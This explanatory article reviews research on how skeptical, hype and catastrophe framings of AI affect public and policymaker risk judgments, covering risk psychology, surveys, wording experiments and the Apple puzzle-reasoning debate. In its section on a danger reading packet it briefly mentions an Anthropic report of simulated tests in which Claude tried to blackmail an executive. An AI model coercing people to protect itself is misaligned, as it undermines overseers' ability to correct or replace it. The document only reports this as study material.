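# How skeptical framings of AI capability shape public and policymaker perception of AI risk

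## Three stories about AI and how they reach a judgment of risk

Public perception of AI risk is what people outside the field believe about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Researchers study it with opinion surveys and experiments, and their work multiplied after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Governments have reason to follow it because voters' views influence which rules a democracy adopts, and lawmakers form their own views partly from the same news stories, speeches and company announcements as everyone else.

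Most people cannot check for themselves what the most advanced AI systems can do, so they rely on journalists, scientists, executives and politicians, who describe the same technology in very different ways. *Framing* means presenting a subject in a way that emphasizes some of its features over others. One speaker describes a chatbot as a program that guesses the next word, while another describes it as a machine that passes medical exams. Both descriptions may be true, but listeners will come away with different ideas of the chatbot.

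A *capability belief* is what a person thinks AI can do now or will be able to do by a given date. A *risk judgment* is how likely and how bad a person thinks a harm from AI is. Both are separate from support for a policy, such as a licensing rule or a pause in development, and a message can change any one of the three without changing the others. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, an overview of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act.

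### Skepticism, hype and catastrophe

Three stories recur in public talk about AI. A *skeptical framing* plays down what AI can do or will soon do. For example, the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, described a language model as a system that strings words together by their likelihood, without reference to meaning. A *hype narrative* promises large benefits or breakthroughs, usually soon. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. A *catastrophe narrative* warns that AI may cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence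 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei was among the hundreds of researchers and executives who signed it, so the same person can tell two of these stories.

Skeptics make three separate claims, and listeners easily run them together:

- The "only prediction" claim is that AI merely predicts text or matches patterns and does not think or understand. It concerns what kind of thing AI is. Someone could accept it and still expect a very good predictor to write working software.
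- The "overhyped" claim is that AI performs worse than advertised, or that its progress has stalled. It concerns performance, so a new generation of systems can make it out of date.
- The "sales pitch" claim is that warnings about powerful AI are marketing by the companies that build it. It concerns the motives of the people who give the warnings. A company could profit from a warning that is also correct.

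Skeptical framing also appears where readers may not notice it. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) review earlier research on public opinion and, in passing, describe artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) as still largely fictional.

People who doubt what AI can do may still consider it dangerous. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns about the energy that training consumes, the prejudices that models absorb from web text, and readers who find meaning in fluent sentences that have none behind them. The last warning depends on skepticism about AI, because there would be less to fear from people trusting a system that understood what it wrote.

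Research on public attitudes has tended to miss this kind of concern. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, point out that much of it presumes that AI tools work. They gave 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot, Waso, goes wrong. In one of the 24 scenarios, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for nut-free recipes. Participants widely recognized failures visible in the output, such as false statements presented as fact. They were often unaware of failures that arise earlier, such as in how developers collect and use data. Someone who has been persuaded that AI is unreliable has good reason to worry about a scenario like the recipes, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

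### What makes a technology seem risky

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate the risk of many hazards at once, an approach called the psychometric paradigm. *Rating the Risks* describes one such exercise with thirty activities and technologies. Participants gave the safest item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Risk experts' ratings closely followed the estimated number of deaths each year, while ordinary people's ratings followed it only moderately.

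Nuclear power is the clearest example of the gap. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students ranked it the riskiest item on the list, while the experts thought it much less risky. Asked about a disastrous year, almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. A government safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

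The researchers then had people rate the same hazards on nine qualities, such as how voluntary, controllable and dreaded they were. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable quality. Ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to kill, together with people's own estimates of deaths, predicted the judgments of the students and the League members almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' judgments. Some qualities also tended to occur together, and Slovic's later work, reviewed in *Perception of risk* (1987), made two such groups standard, called dread and unfamiliarity. Both are associated with higher perceived risk, dread much more strongly.

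This could carry over to AI. People who tell a catastrophe narrative describe AI much as the public saw nuclear power in the 1970s, as uncontrollable, imposed on everyone and possibly fatal to many at once. The "only prediction" claim could have the opposite effect, because it makes a strange technology sound like the autocomplete on a phone, which few people dread.

A second line of work concerns feeling. The more useful a technology seems to people, the safer it seems, even though actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because societies tend to get rid of things that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explained this with the *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge both risk and benefit from their overall good or bad feeling about the technology. Someone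 who feels that a technology is good therefore rates its risks low and its benefits high. If this explanation is right, experimenters should find that a text about only a technology's benefits also changes how risky people think it is, and vice versa.

The team had just over 200 students rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then gave each student short texts of one type (high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit). The students then rated everything again. Among those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Its benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

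Twenty years later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. Three of the four texts had the expected spillover. Praising a technology's benefits lowered its risk ratings by about 0.6 points, playing down its risks raised its benefit ratings by about 0.7, and stressing its risks lowered its benefit ratings by about 1.0. The text that played down benefits led readers to judge the technology less useful but not riskier; its risk ratings fell by 0.14.

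Because of that exception, the replication gives little reason to expect that calling AI "overhyped" will make people fear it more, although a strict reading of the affect heuristic predicts that they would like it less and so fear it more. The replication does give reason to expect that a hype narrative will make AI seem safer and that a catastrophe narrative will make it seem less useful. However, the technologies studied were old ones with settled reputations, and neither team measured whether feelings linked perceived benefit to perceived risk. Efendic and colleagues accept that people could be reasoning from one to the other.

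Most people know little about AI, so they might judge its risk by how much they trust the authorities who manage it, but the evidence for this is weak. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that people rely on such trust when they know little about a hazard, but not when they have knowledge of their own. Their study had only 91 participants, and Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, contradicted it in a preregistered replication (one with its plan fixed in advance) with 1,070 people and 33 hazards. Their further analyses hinted that trust matters more where people feel they have too little personal control over a threat, but this is tentative because they had not preregistered those analyses.

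It is also unclear whether distrust of AI companies makes people more alarmed about AI or alarm about AI makes them distrust the companies. Siegrist's (2021) review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, concluded that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group, and that most studies are surveys, which give limited information about causality. Cultural cognition, the tendency to judge risks in ways that fit the values of one's group, complicates the question further. These uncertainties matter most for the "sales pitch" claim, because it works entirely by lowering trust in the people who warn about AI.

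### How benefit and risk add up for AI

Brauner's group at RWTH Aachen University applied the psychometric approach to AI. They asked 1,100 German adults to rate statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements on how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) compares these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. On a scale from −100 to +100, the two groups' average ratings were as follows.

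| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | +12.7 | +25.2 |
| Risky | +34.7 | +19.3 |
| Useful | −5.2 | +15.3 |
| Positive overall | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The researchers used a regression to measure how strongly perceived benefit and perceived risk each predict people's overall view of AI when the other is held fixed. They reported standardized coefficients, where 0 means no relation and values further from 0 mean a stronger one. Among the public, the coefficient was 0.703 for benefit and −0.361 for risk, so perceived benefit predicted their overall view about twice as strongly as perceived risk. Among the experts, the coefficients were 0.623 and −0.195, so benefit was about three times as strong a predictor as risk.

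The earlier analysis by Brauner and colleagues used the same 1,100 Germans, so it does not provide independent confirmation. It differed in comparing the 71 developments by how much people welcomed each one on average. Perceived benefit was still more strongly related to these averages than perceived risk (0.672 against −0.490), though by a narrower margin.

These correlations are between answers that people gave within the same few minutes. If a single good or bad feeling influenced all the answers, as the affect heuristic implies, they would correlate strongly almost automatically. The correlations therefore don't show that talk about benefits sways people twice as much as talk about risks. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, texts about risk changed perceived benefit at least as much as texts about benefit changed perceived risk.

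The likelihood ratings mattered little, and this finding is more telling for skeptical framing. Germans who expected more from AI saw slightly more risk in it (a correlation of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match) and slightly more benefit (0.14), but their overall judgment was no different. This is partly because the questionnaire told people to assume that a development had come true before they judged it positive or negative, so their answers left out how likely they thought it was. The contrast between the groups is harder to explain away, because the experts expected more of these developments to happen and still rated them less risky. Believing in AI's powers is clearly different from fearing AI, and changing one does not necessarily change the other.

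### A simple model

A little arithmetic helps to keep them apart. Take some harm, and some ability that AI may or may not acquire by a given date. A person's judged chance of the harm then splits in two:

perceived chance of harm = P(capable) × P(harm if capable) + P(not capable) × P(harm if not capable)

P is the probability a person assigns. Suppose the harm is mass unemployment among office workers, and "capable" means that AI can do most office work within ten years. To illustrate with invented numbers, imagine a citizen who thinks AI has a 0.6 chance of becoming capable. She puts the chance of mass unemployment at 0.2 if it does and 0.05 if it does not, since employers might still cut jobs because of promises about AI. Her judged chance of harm is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

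The citizen then reads a skeptical article, and P(capable) drops to 0.2. The sum becomes 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08, so worry about unemployment falls by almost half.

But take a different harm, in which an agency uses AI to decide on welfare claims and wrongly refuses many people. Here a weak system is the dangerous one, so let the chance of harm be 0.05 if AI is capable and 0.20 if it is not. Before the article the judged chance is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. Afterwards it is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.17. The same article, with the same effect on the same belief, has made this citizen more worried. (This assumes that the agency goes on using the system. If the skeptics also persuade the agency to drop it, the harm goes away.)

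The general rule is short. When only the capability belief changes, the judged chance of harm changes by

change in P(capable) × [P(harm if capable) − P(harm if not capable)]

so everything turns on whether the harm needs AI to work or needs it to fail. In the unemployment case the bracket is +0.15 and in the welfare case −0.15, and the drop of 0.4 in P(capable) becomes a fall of 0.06 in one and a rise of 0.06 in the other.

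The other stories act on other terms. The table gives one plausible guess for each, again with invented numbers.

| Message | P(capable) | P(unemployment if capable) | Judged chance of mass unemployment | Judged chance of wrongly refused claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| "Only prediction" or "overhyped" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| "Sales pitch" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
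| Hype narrative | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| Catastrophe narrative | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.295 | 0.095 |

The row for the "sales pitch" claim ends at 0.08, the same as the row for the other skeptical claims, but for a different reason. Its audience still thinks AI will be powerful but no longer believes the people who warn about the consequences. A poll that asked only "how worried are you?" would not distinguish the two audiences, though they would presumably react quite differently to the next impressive product. In practice, a "sales pitch" message may also lower P(capable), since the people who warn about AI are often the people who advertise it. The "only prediction" claim could also lower more than P(capable), because a listener may decide that a text predictor has no aims of its own and so could never escape human control, however capable it became.

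A hype narrative can raise or lower the judged risk. It increases P(capable), which on its own would raise the judged chance of unemployment from 0.14 to 0.185. But if it also makes AI seem benign, as the affect heuristic suggests, P(harm if capable) falls. With these numbers, the judged chance of unemployment ends up below 0.14 if P(harm if capable) drops below 0.15. Finding out which effect is larger requires measurement.

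The model has no term for how bad a harm is, which matters a great deal for the largest harms. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts, who rated 18 dangers separately for likelihood and impact. Both groups thought existential risks, those of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms but much more damaging. A voter who lowers an already small estimate of the chance of extinction may still want the government to act. The model also assumes that people keep their beliefs consistent, but the weak link between likelihood and risk in the German data suggests that many do not. A frightening image can raise worry without changing a person's estimate of what AI can do.

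Skeptical framing may shift worry from one harm to another as well as reduce it. People who come to think that AI is weak would probably worry less about lost jobs and lost control, and more about bad advice and wrongful decisions.

### How a framing experiment works

To test a prediction of this kind, researchers run a *framing experiment*: they randomly assign people to different messages, then compare their answers. Outside an experiment, people who read skeptical articles about AI may already have been skeptical, or may be older or more hostile to technology companies, and no survey can fully separate these influences from the effect of the articles. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so any later difference between them must come from the messages or from chance, which statisticians can quantify.

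Many researchers also ask the questions beforehand. In another invented example, average worry on a ten-point scale falls from 6.0 to 5.5 among people who read a skeptical text, and from 6.0 to 5.8 among people who read something unrelated. The second group's drop of 0.2 comes merely from answering twice, so the skeptical text accounts for only the other 0.3 of the first group's drop. People also remember their first answers and like to be consistent, which can distort the second set. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on human-like wording about AI, addressed this when it asked whether the user, the developer or the AI system itself bore most responsibility for an accident. It described different accidents before and after, matched for severity and for the parties involved. It also asked separately about loss of human control, replacement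 of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society, because an experimenter needs separate questions to see worry move from one harm to another.

Averages hide much of the variation between cases. In the experiment by Finucane and colleagues, the texts changed ratings in the intended direction in only half of cases, left them unchanged in a third, and moved them in the opposite direction in a sixth. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that survey results on AI depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, so a text that affects "concern" may not affect "fear".

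The more serious limits concern how well the results apply outside the study. Most participants answer minutes after reading, so researchers have to contact them again to learn whether the change lasts. Participants also read what the researcher gives them once, attentively, and usually without hearing a counterargument. In ordinary life, people partly choose what they read, and in one day they may see a skeptical column, a product launch and a famous scientist's warning, and hear a friend's opinion of all three. An experiment can show that a message is able to change minds, but how many it has changed also depends on who read it, how often, and what else they heard that day.

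## Messages that say AI is only prediction

People who say AI is only prediction often object to saying that a chatbot "thinks", "knows" or "hallucinates", because they believe those verbs belong to minds. In 2022 Emily Bender criticized "hallucination" for suggesting that a program has experiences and perceives things. In a 2026 article she, Nanna Inie and Peter Zukerman asked for "accurate nomenclature" in place of "wishful mnemonics". The second phrase comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for names that fool the people who choose them. For example, a programmer who labels a piece of code UNDERSTAND may start to feel that the program understands.

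Critics of anthropomorphic (human-like) language advise against it because they think it suggests human-like abilities and leads readers to believe that AI can do more than it can. They argue that this belief then feeds fears about lost jobs or encourages officials to trust AI with serious decisions, as when police use facial recognition. If they are right, switching to plain mechanical wording should lower these beliefs and could largely correct the public's idea of AI.

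Critics are right that everyday wording can make AI sound like a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker who means something. The review collects proposed substitutes, such as "the AI's output contains the answer" for "the AI knows the answer" and "intermediate computations" for a model's "reasoning". The proposals for replacing "hallucination" include "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit", so the critics don't agree on the accurate word.

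None of this shows that readers believe anything different after meeting the substitutes. An early test came from the critics' own side: in 2024 Inie, Bender and two colleagues compared human-like and plain descriptions of AI systems, and found that the wording made no overall difference to how much people trusted the systems. Betty Li Hou, Sophie Hao and two colleagues then ran a broader test, the 2026 experiment *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

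### The same articles with different verbs

Hou and colleagues took three published articles about language models, the technology behind chatbots, and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. They wrote two versions of each article, one of which describes AI in more mechanical terms. Some edits replace a verb that people associate with humans with a blander one, so that "AI is crafting content" becomes "AI is producing content". Others present AI as a tool that someone uses, as in "AI is being used to craft content". Many of the mechanical sentences combine both edits.

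| Human-like version | Mechanical version |
|---|---|
| Nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" | Nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them" |
| New models "spend more time thinking before they respond" | New models "undergo a more in-depth computational process before generating outputs" |
| Models suddenly "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on" | Accuracy stays low "before all of a sudden improving" |
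| Recommendation systems are "smart engines" | Recommendation systems are "complex sets of algorithms" |

The editing was thorough enough to change one researcher's comparison, in the articles, of AI to "a car that can drive 300 miles per hour". In the mechanical version, the car is one "that you can drive", so a person does the driving.

The final sample was 815 Americans without a background in computing, after the team dropped everyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right. Most read one packet of seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of the two wordings. Before and after, they answered questions that the team combined into 13 outcomes, including whether AI will match human doctors.

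The team estimated the effect of the wording by subtracting the average change among readers of the mechanical version from the average change among readers of the human-like one. One question asked about AI's effect on society, on a five-point scale where higher is better. The average answer rose from 2.20 to 2.33 among people who read the human-like articles on language models, and from 1.84 to 1.97 among those who read the mechanical ones. Both groups rose by 0.13, so the estimated effect of the wording on this question is zero.

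An ordinary significance test can't show whether a zero like this means there is no effect or there were too few people to detect one, so the team used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here that the wording makes no difference and that it makes some difference. A Bayes factor of 8 in favor of no difference means the data are eight times as probable under that hypothesis as under the other. The team treated anything below 3 as inconclusive, 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

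With the language-model and recommendation packets pooled, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. It was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years. For language models alone, the evidence favored no effect on seven outcomes and was unclear on the rest.

How much comfort to take from these numbers depends on what "some difference" means. The team had to specify in advance how large an effect it expected if there was one, and it chose a typical size of one-eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point question. When the observed difference is zero, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect reduces to

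√(1 + τ²/s²)

where τ is the expected size of an effect and s is the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move the estimate. For the society question among readers on language models, the published figures imply an s of about 0.076. With τ at 0.5 the formula gives 6.6. With τ at 0.25 it gives 3.4, from exactly the same data. The team reran its analysis with the smaller value and judged the results broadly consistent, but for language models only two of the 13 outcomes still passed the threshold of 3. The experiment is good evidence against wording effects of half a point, and much weaker evidence against effects of a tenth.

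The two questions closest to the critics' argument are those that most directly measure beliefs about AI capability. The share of people expecting AI to match doctors within 10 to 20 years stayed at 39 percent after the human-like articles on language models and fell from 40 to 35 percent after the mechanical ones. The share expecting the same for teachers rose from 30 to 34 percent after the human-like articles, and the gap between the two versions was close to statistically significant (p = 0.052). Both differences are in the direction the critics predict, but with 13 outcomes, at least one result this close to significance would occur about half the time even if wording had no effect. No wording effect remained significant after the team corrected for running so many tests.

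### A packet about danger

A null result might only mean that people don't change their minds in a 38-minute online study. To check, Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group, with 97 people in the final sample, warnings about AI to read: extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper profile of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton after he left Google, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

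These readers' rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change), and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85 (a Bayes factor of 37). A Bayes factor of 7 favored no change in their expectations about AI replacing human workers. So the packet made people more worried about AI without making them think it would do more jobs, which fits the view that risk judgments don't simply follow capability beliefs.

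The team compared the danger group only with its own earlier answers, and for some topics the questions differed before and after, so a few of the changes are hard to interpret without the other four groups. Confidence in safety testing rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points in those groups on the same pairs of questions, so its fall in the danger group was probably not caused by the change in questions. Agreement with statements about losing control of AI dropped in every group, presumably because the later statements were more extreme (one was that people might become unable to turn AI off). It dropped by only 0.14 points in the danger group, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the others. The danger packet may therefore have raised fear of losing control as well, although the team's own test of that outcome was inconclusive.

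Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, and their reading packets suggest why. Both language-model packets included OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model, and the quiz for both included a question whose correct answer was that the model performed like PhD students on hard benchmarks. Readers could learn this even from a sentence about "computational processes," so both packets gave them the same evidence about what AI can do, despite using different verbs.

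Participants' experience probably matters too. Nearly nine in ten had used a chatbot, so they already had their own idea of what it could do before reading the text. People also often use human-like verbs for machines without meaning much by them, as when they say a printer "refuses" to print.

### Explaining next-word prediction

Changing the verbs used to describe AI is a small intervention, and the "only prediction" claim usually also explains how AI works. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such an explanation in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 Americans, most of whom knew little about AI, to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video.

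In the machine video, the narrator says that language models "simply predict what word comes next". Given "My favorite summer activity is going to the", a model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and picks one of the most likely, such as "beach". The tool video covers uses and tips, such as asking for "the top tourist attractions in Paris" instead of just asking about Paris. In the companion video, the narrator compares a conversation with a language model to one with "a close friend who truly cares about you".

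Everyone then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The companion video raised the average to 2.76, against 2.40 in the other three groups combined. The researchers sorted the capacities into three types by how people's ratings clustered:

| Type of capacity | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
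| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The machine video, which explained that a chatbot picks likely next words, did not reliably lower any of this. People who watched it attributed about as much of a mind to the chatbot as people who watched no video.

Part of the reason could be a *floor effect*, which occurs when answers are already so near the bottom of a scale that they have little room to fall. Across all groups, ratings of emotional capacities averaged 1.75 and physiological ones 1.12, on a scale that starts at 1. Viewers mostly didn't believe that chatbots have feelings, so the video could do little to reduce that belief. A floor effect cannot explain why the cognitive ratings also stayed the same, since they averaged 4.60, above the middle of the scale. Perhaps viewers saw no conflict between predicting words and reasoning or remembering,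 since nobody in the video denies that language models can do those things.

The machine video did change how people felt. Its viewers rated their overall feelings about language models at 4.98 out of 7, against 4.48 for people who saw no video, and were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). This is evidence against the idea that a mechanical explanation reduces enthusiasm. If the affect heuristic holds here, people who feel better about AI should also judge it less risky, but the study did not measure perceived risk.

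Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of behavior. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Some of Theta's answers were contradictory, for example stating that diving there is possible and then mentioning a complete ban.

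The companion video again raised belief in mental capacities. Overall reliance on Theta hardly varied. People gave the same answer as Theta 75.1 percent of the time after the machine video and 75.8 percent after no video. A difference appeared only when Theta contradicted itself. Across all participants, agreement fell from 85 percent with consistent answers to 62 percent with inconsistent ones. Among people who had watched the machine video, it fell from 87 to 57 percent.

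The explanation seems to have made people more alert to self-contradictory answers without making them distrust the system in general. That is a modest success for the "only prediction" message, and arguably a better result than general suspicion. But half of those answers were correct, so agreeing with them less often does not necessarily mean people were right more often.

In the second study, some participants rated the mental capacities before answering the questions with Theta and others rated them afterwards. Those who rated them afterwards gave lower cognitive ratings, both among people who had seen the companion video (5.41 against 5.83) and among people who had seen the tool video (4.79 against 5.33). There was no reliable difference across all four groups together, so this is tentative. Still, eight rounds with an unreliable assistant appear to have lowered the ratings of people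 who had just heard AI praised, which a clear account of next-word prediction did not do.

### Denying outright that AI has a mind

*Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for advocates from the American nonprofit FrameWorks Institute, recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data. It also advises against metaphors in which AI thinks, decides or knows on its own. The institute wants to make room for conversations about bias, power and accountability, so it recommends this skeptical description partly to raise concern about some of AI's harms.

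The methods supplement to the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot test of such definitions with 250 people. Each person rated nine statements, including "AI can think and reason just like humans can", then read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. All five described AI as a way of processing large amounts of data. One added that AI can't make meaning or predictions like humans, and another that it has no awareness or consciousness like theirs. Afterwards, 21 percent said their understanding of AI had changed. The institute found that understanding improved between the two rounds and that two definitions worked best: a plain one about patterns and the one that said AI lacks awareness.

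This is weak evidence that the definitions worked. The supplement describes no group that rated the statements twice without reading a definition, so some of the improvement could come from answering the same questions again. One of the nine statements was that AI is designed to search for patterns in data, and people who had just read a paraphrase of it could agree from memory. The pilot also preceded larger surveys that began in July 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, when most people had much less experience of AI than they do now.

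The scoring treats disagreement with "AI can think and reason just like humans can" as better understanding, which is defensible given the words "just like humans." But if someone began to disagree because she doubted that AI can solve hard problems, the test would record a gain in knowledge even though her view had become less accurate.

The larger surveys did include people who read no message, and their results suggest that more detailed messages work better. Two longer texts explained that people choose the data, design the system and interpret its results. Their readers agreed less with the claim that AI does not need humans than the comparison group did, by about 4 and 6 percent. Like the danger packet, these texts shifted beliefs by making a claim about how the world works.

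### What the critics can reply

Critics of human-like language have several good answers to these results, including that the mechanical packets still contained some of it. Hou and colleagues removed "think" and "decide" but kept "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "neural network". Freire and colleagues note that the name "artificial intelligence" encourages comparison with minds. Calling the technology "probabilistic automation", as Inie and Bender's group did in the title of its 2024 paper, might have had more effect, although that study also found no overall effect on trust.

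Another answer is that the experiment separated wording from content in neutral articles, where it is easy to change one without changing the other. In other texts, the verb is part of the claim. The blackmail story in the danger packet is frightening because Claude *threatens* someone. If it said instead that a program outputs text resembling a threat, it would be a different story, and some readers would worry less. The team left the human-like language in the danger packet unchanged, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from those words.

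Critics can reply that half an hour with a plainer text may be too little to undo decades of human-like talk about computers. Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could have effects they did not measure, and that small effects may matter when they reach millions of people. If wording changed the views of only 2 percent of American adults, that would be about five million people. These are good reasons to run longer experiments, but they are not evidence that the critics are right.

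Some evidence also supports their view. Freire and colleagues cite a study by Petersen and Almor in which describing AI as an agent rather than an instrument changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. Hou and colleagues found no such effect on blame, and nobody has yet explained why the results differ. The same review reports that people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest that beliefs about AI's competence matter more for behavior than beliefs about its inner life.

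Finally, the critics can say that a misleading description is bad whether or not it changes people's survey answers. This is the reply that experiments can't refute, and it is strongest for writing aimed at researchers. Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues argue, for instance, that calling a model's intermediate text its "reasoning" has led even experts to overestimate models and pursue questionable lines of research.

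An accurate description of how a model was trained can still mislead people about what it learned. Researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's behavior changed. "It only predicts the next move" was a true description of its training, but a listener who concluded that the model contained nothing like a board would have been wrong. Freire and colleagues, who favor plainer language, accept that human-like terms can be useful shorthand when the writer makes their scope clear. They also warn that people misread Bender's phrase "stochastic parrot" as a denial that AI systems have any capacities or learned structure.

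## Messages that say AI is overhyped or has stalled

In June 2025, a paper by Apple researchers seemed to give experimental support to people who describe AI as a stochastic parrot. It became one of the best-known pieces of evidence cited for the claim that AI is overhyped. Anyone can check that claim against later results more easily than a claim about whether AI really thinks.

In *VET* (2026), the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris sorts public talk about AI by valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (where it is heading). "AI performs worse than advertised" is a claim about effectiveness, while "AI has stalled" is a claim about trajectory. A system can work badly today and improve fast, or work well and stop improving, so evidence against one claim may not count against the other.

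### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Because questions from the usual mathematics tests may have leaked into the models' training data, the researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

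The team gave each model 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. It compared two of the reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that do not write out their working. The versions without written working did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. The reasoning models also wrote less working as they neared their breaking point, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The team suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

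Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved. He also argued that models cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short because the answers were so long. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he acknowledged that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

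Answer length explains less of the models' failure than Lawsen suggested. By his own estimate, a move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models produce), so an eight-disk answer needs about 2,550. Apple's limit was 64,000 tokens, which an answer would exceed only at 13 disks, but most models were failing before nine. Lawsen says the models *chose* to stop early. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle came at around move 40, well before length could matter. They dropped the impossible crossings and the largest Hanoi puzzles but kept their conclusion, since models were already failing River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

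The word "collapse" can sound more drastic than it is, because a model's success rate can drop sharply on larger puzzles even if its skill at each move stays the same. A model that gets each move right 99.5 percent of the time would finish the five-disk puzzle in 86 percent of attempts, the eight-disk puzzle in 28 percent and the ten-disk puzzle in 0.6 percent. The real failures were less regular, however. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, so something other than a constant error rate was involved.

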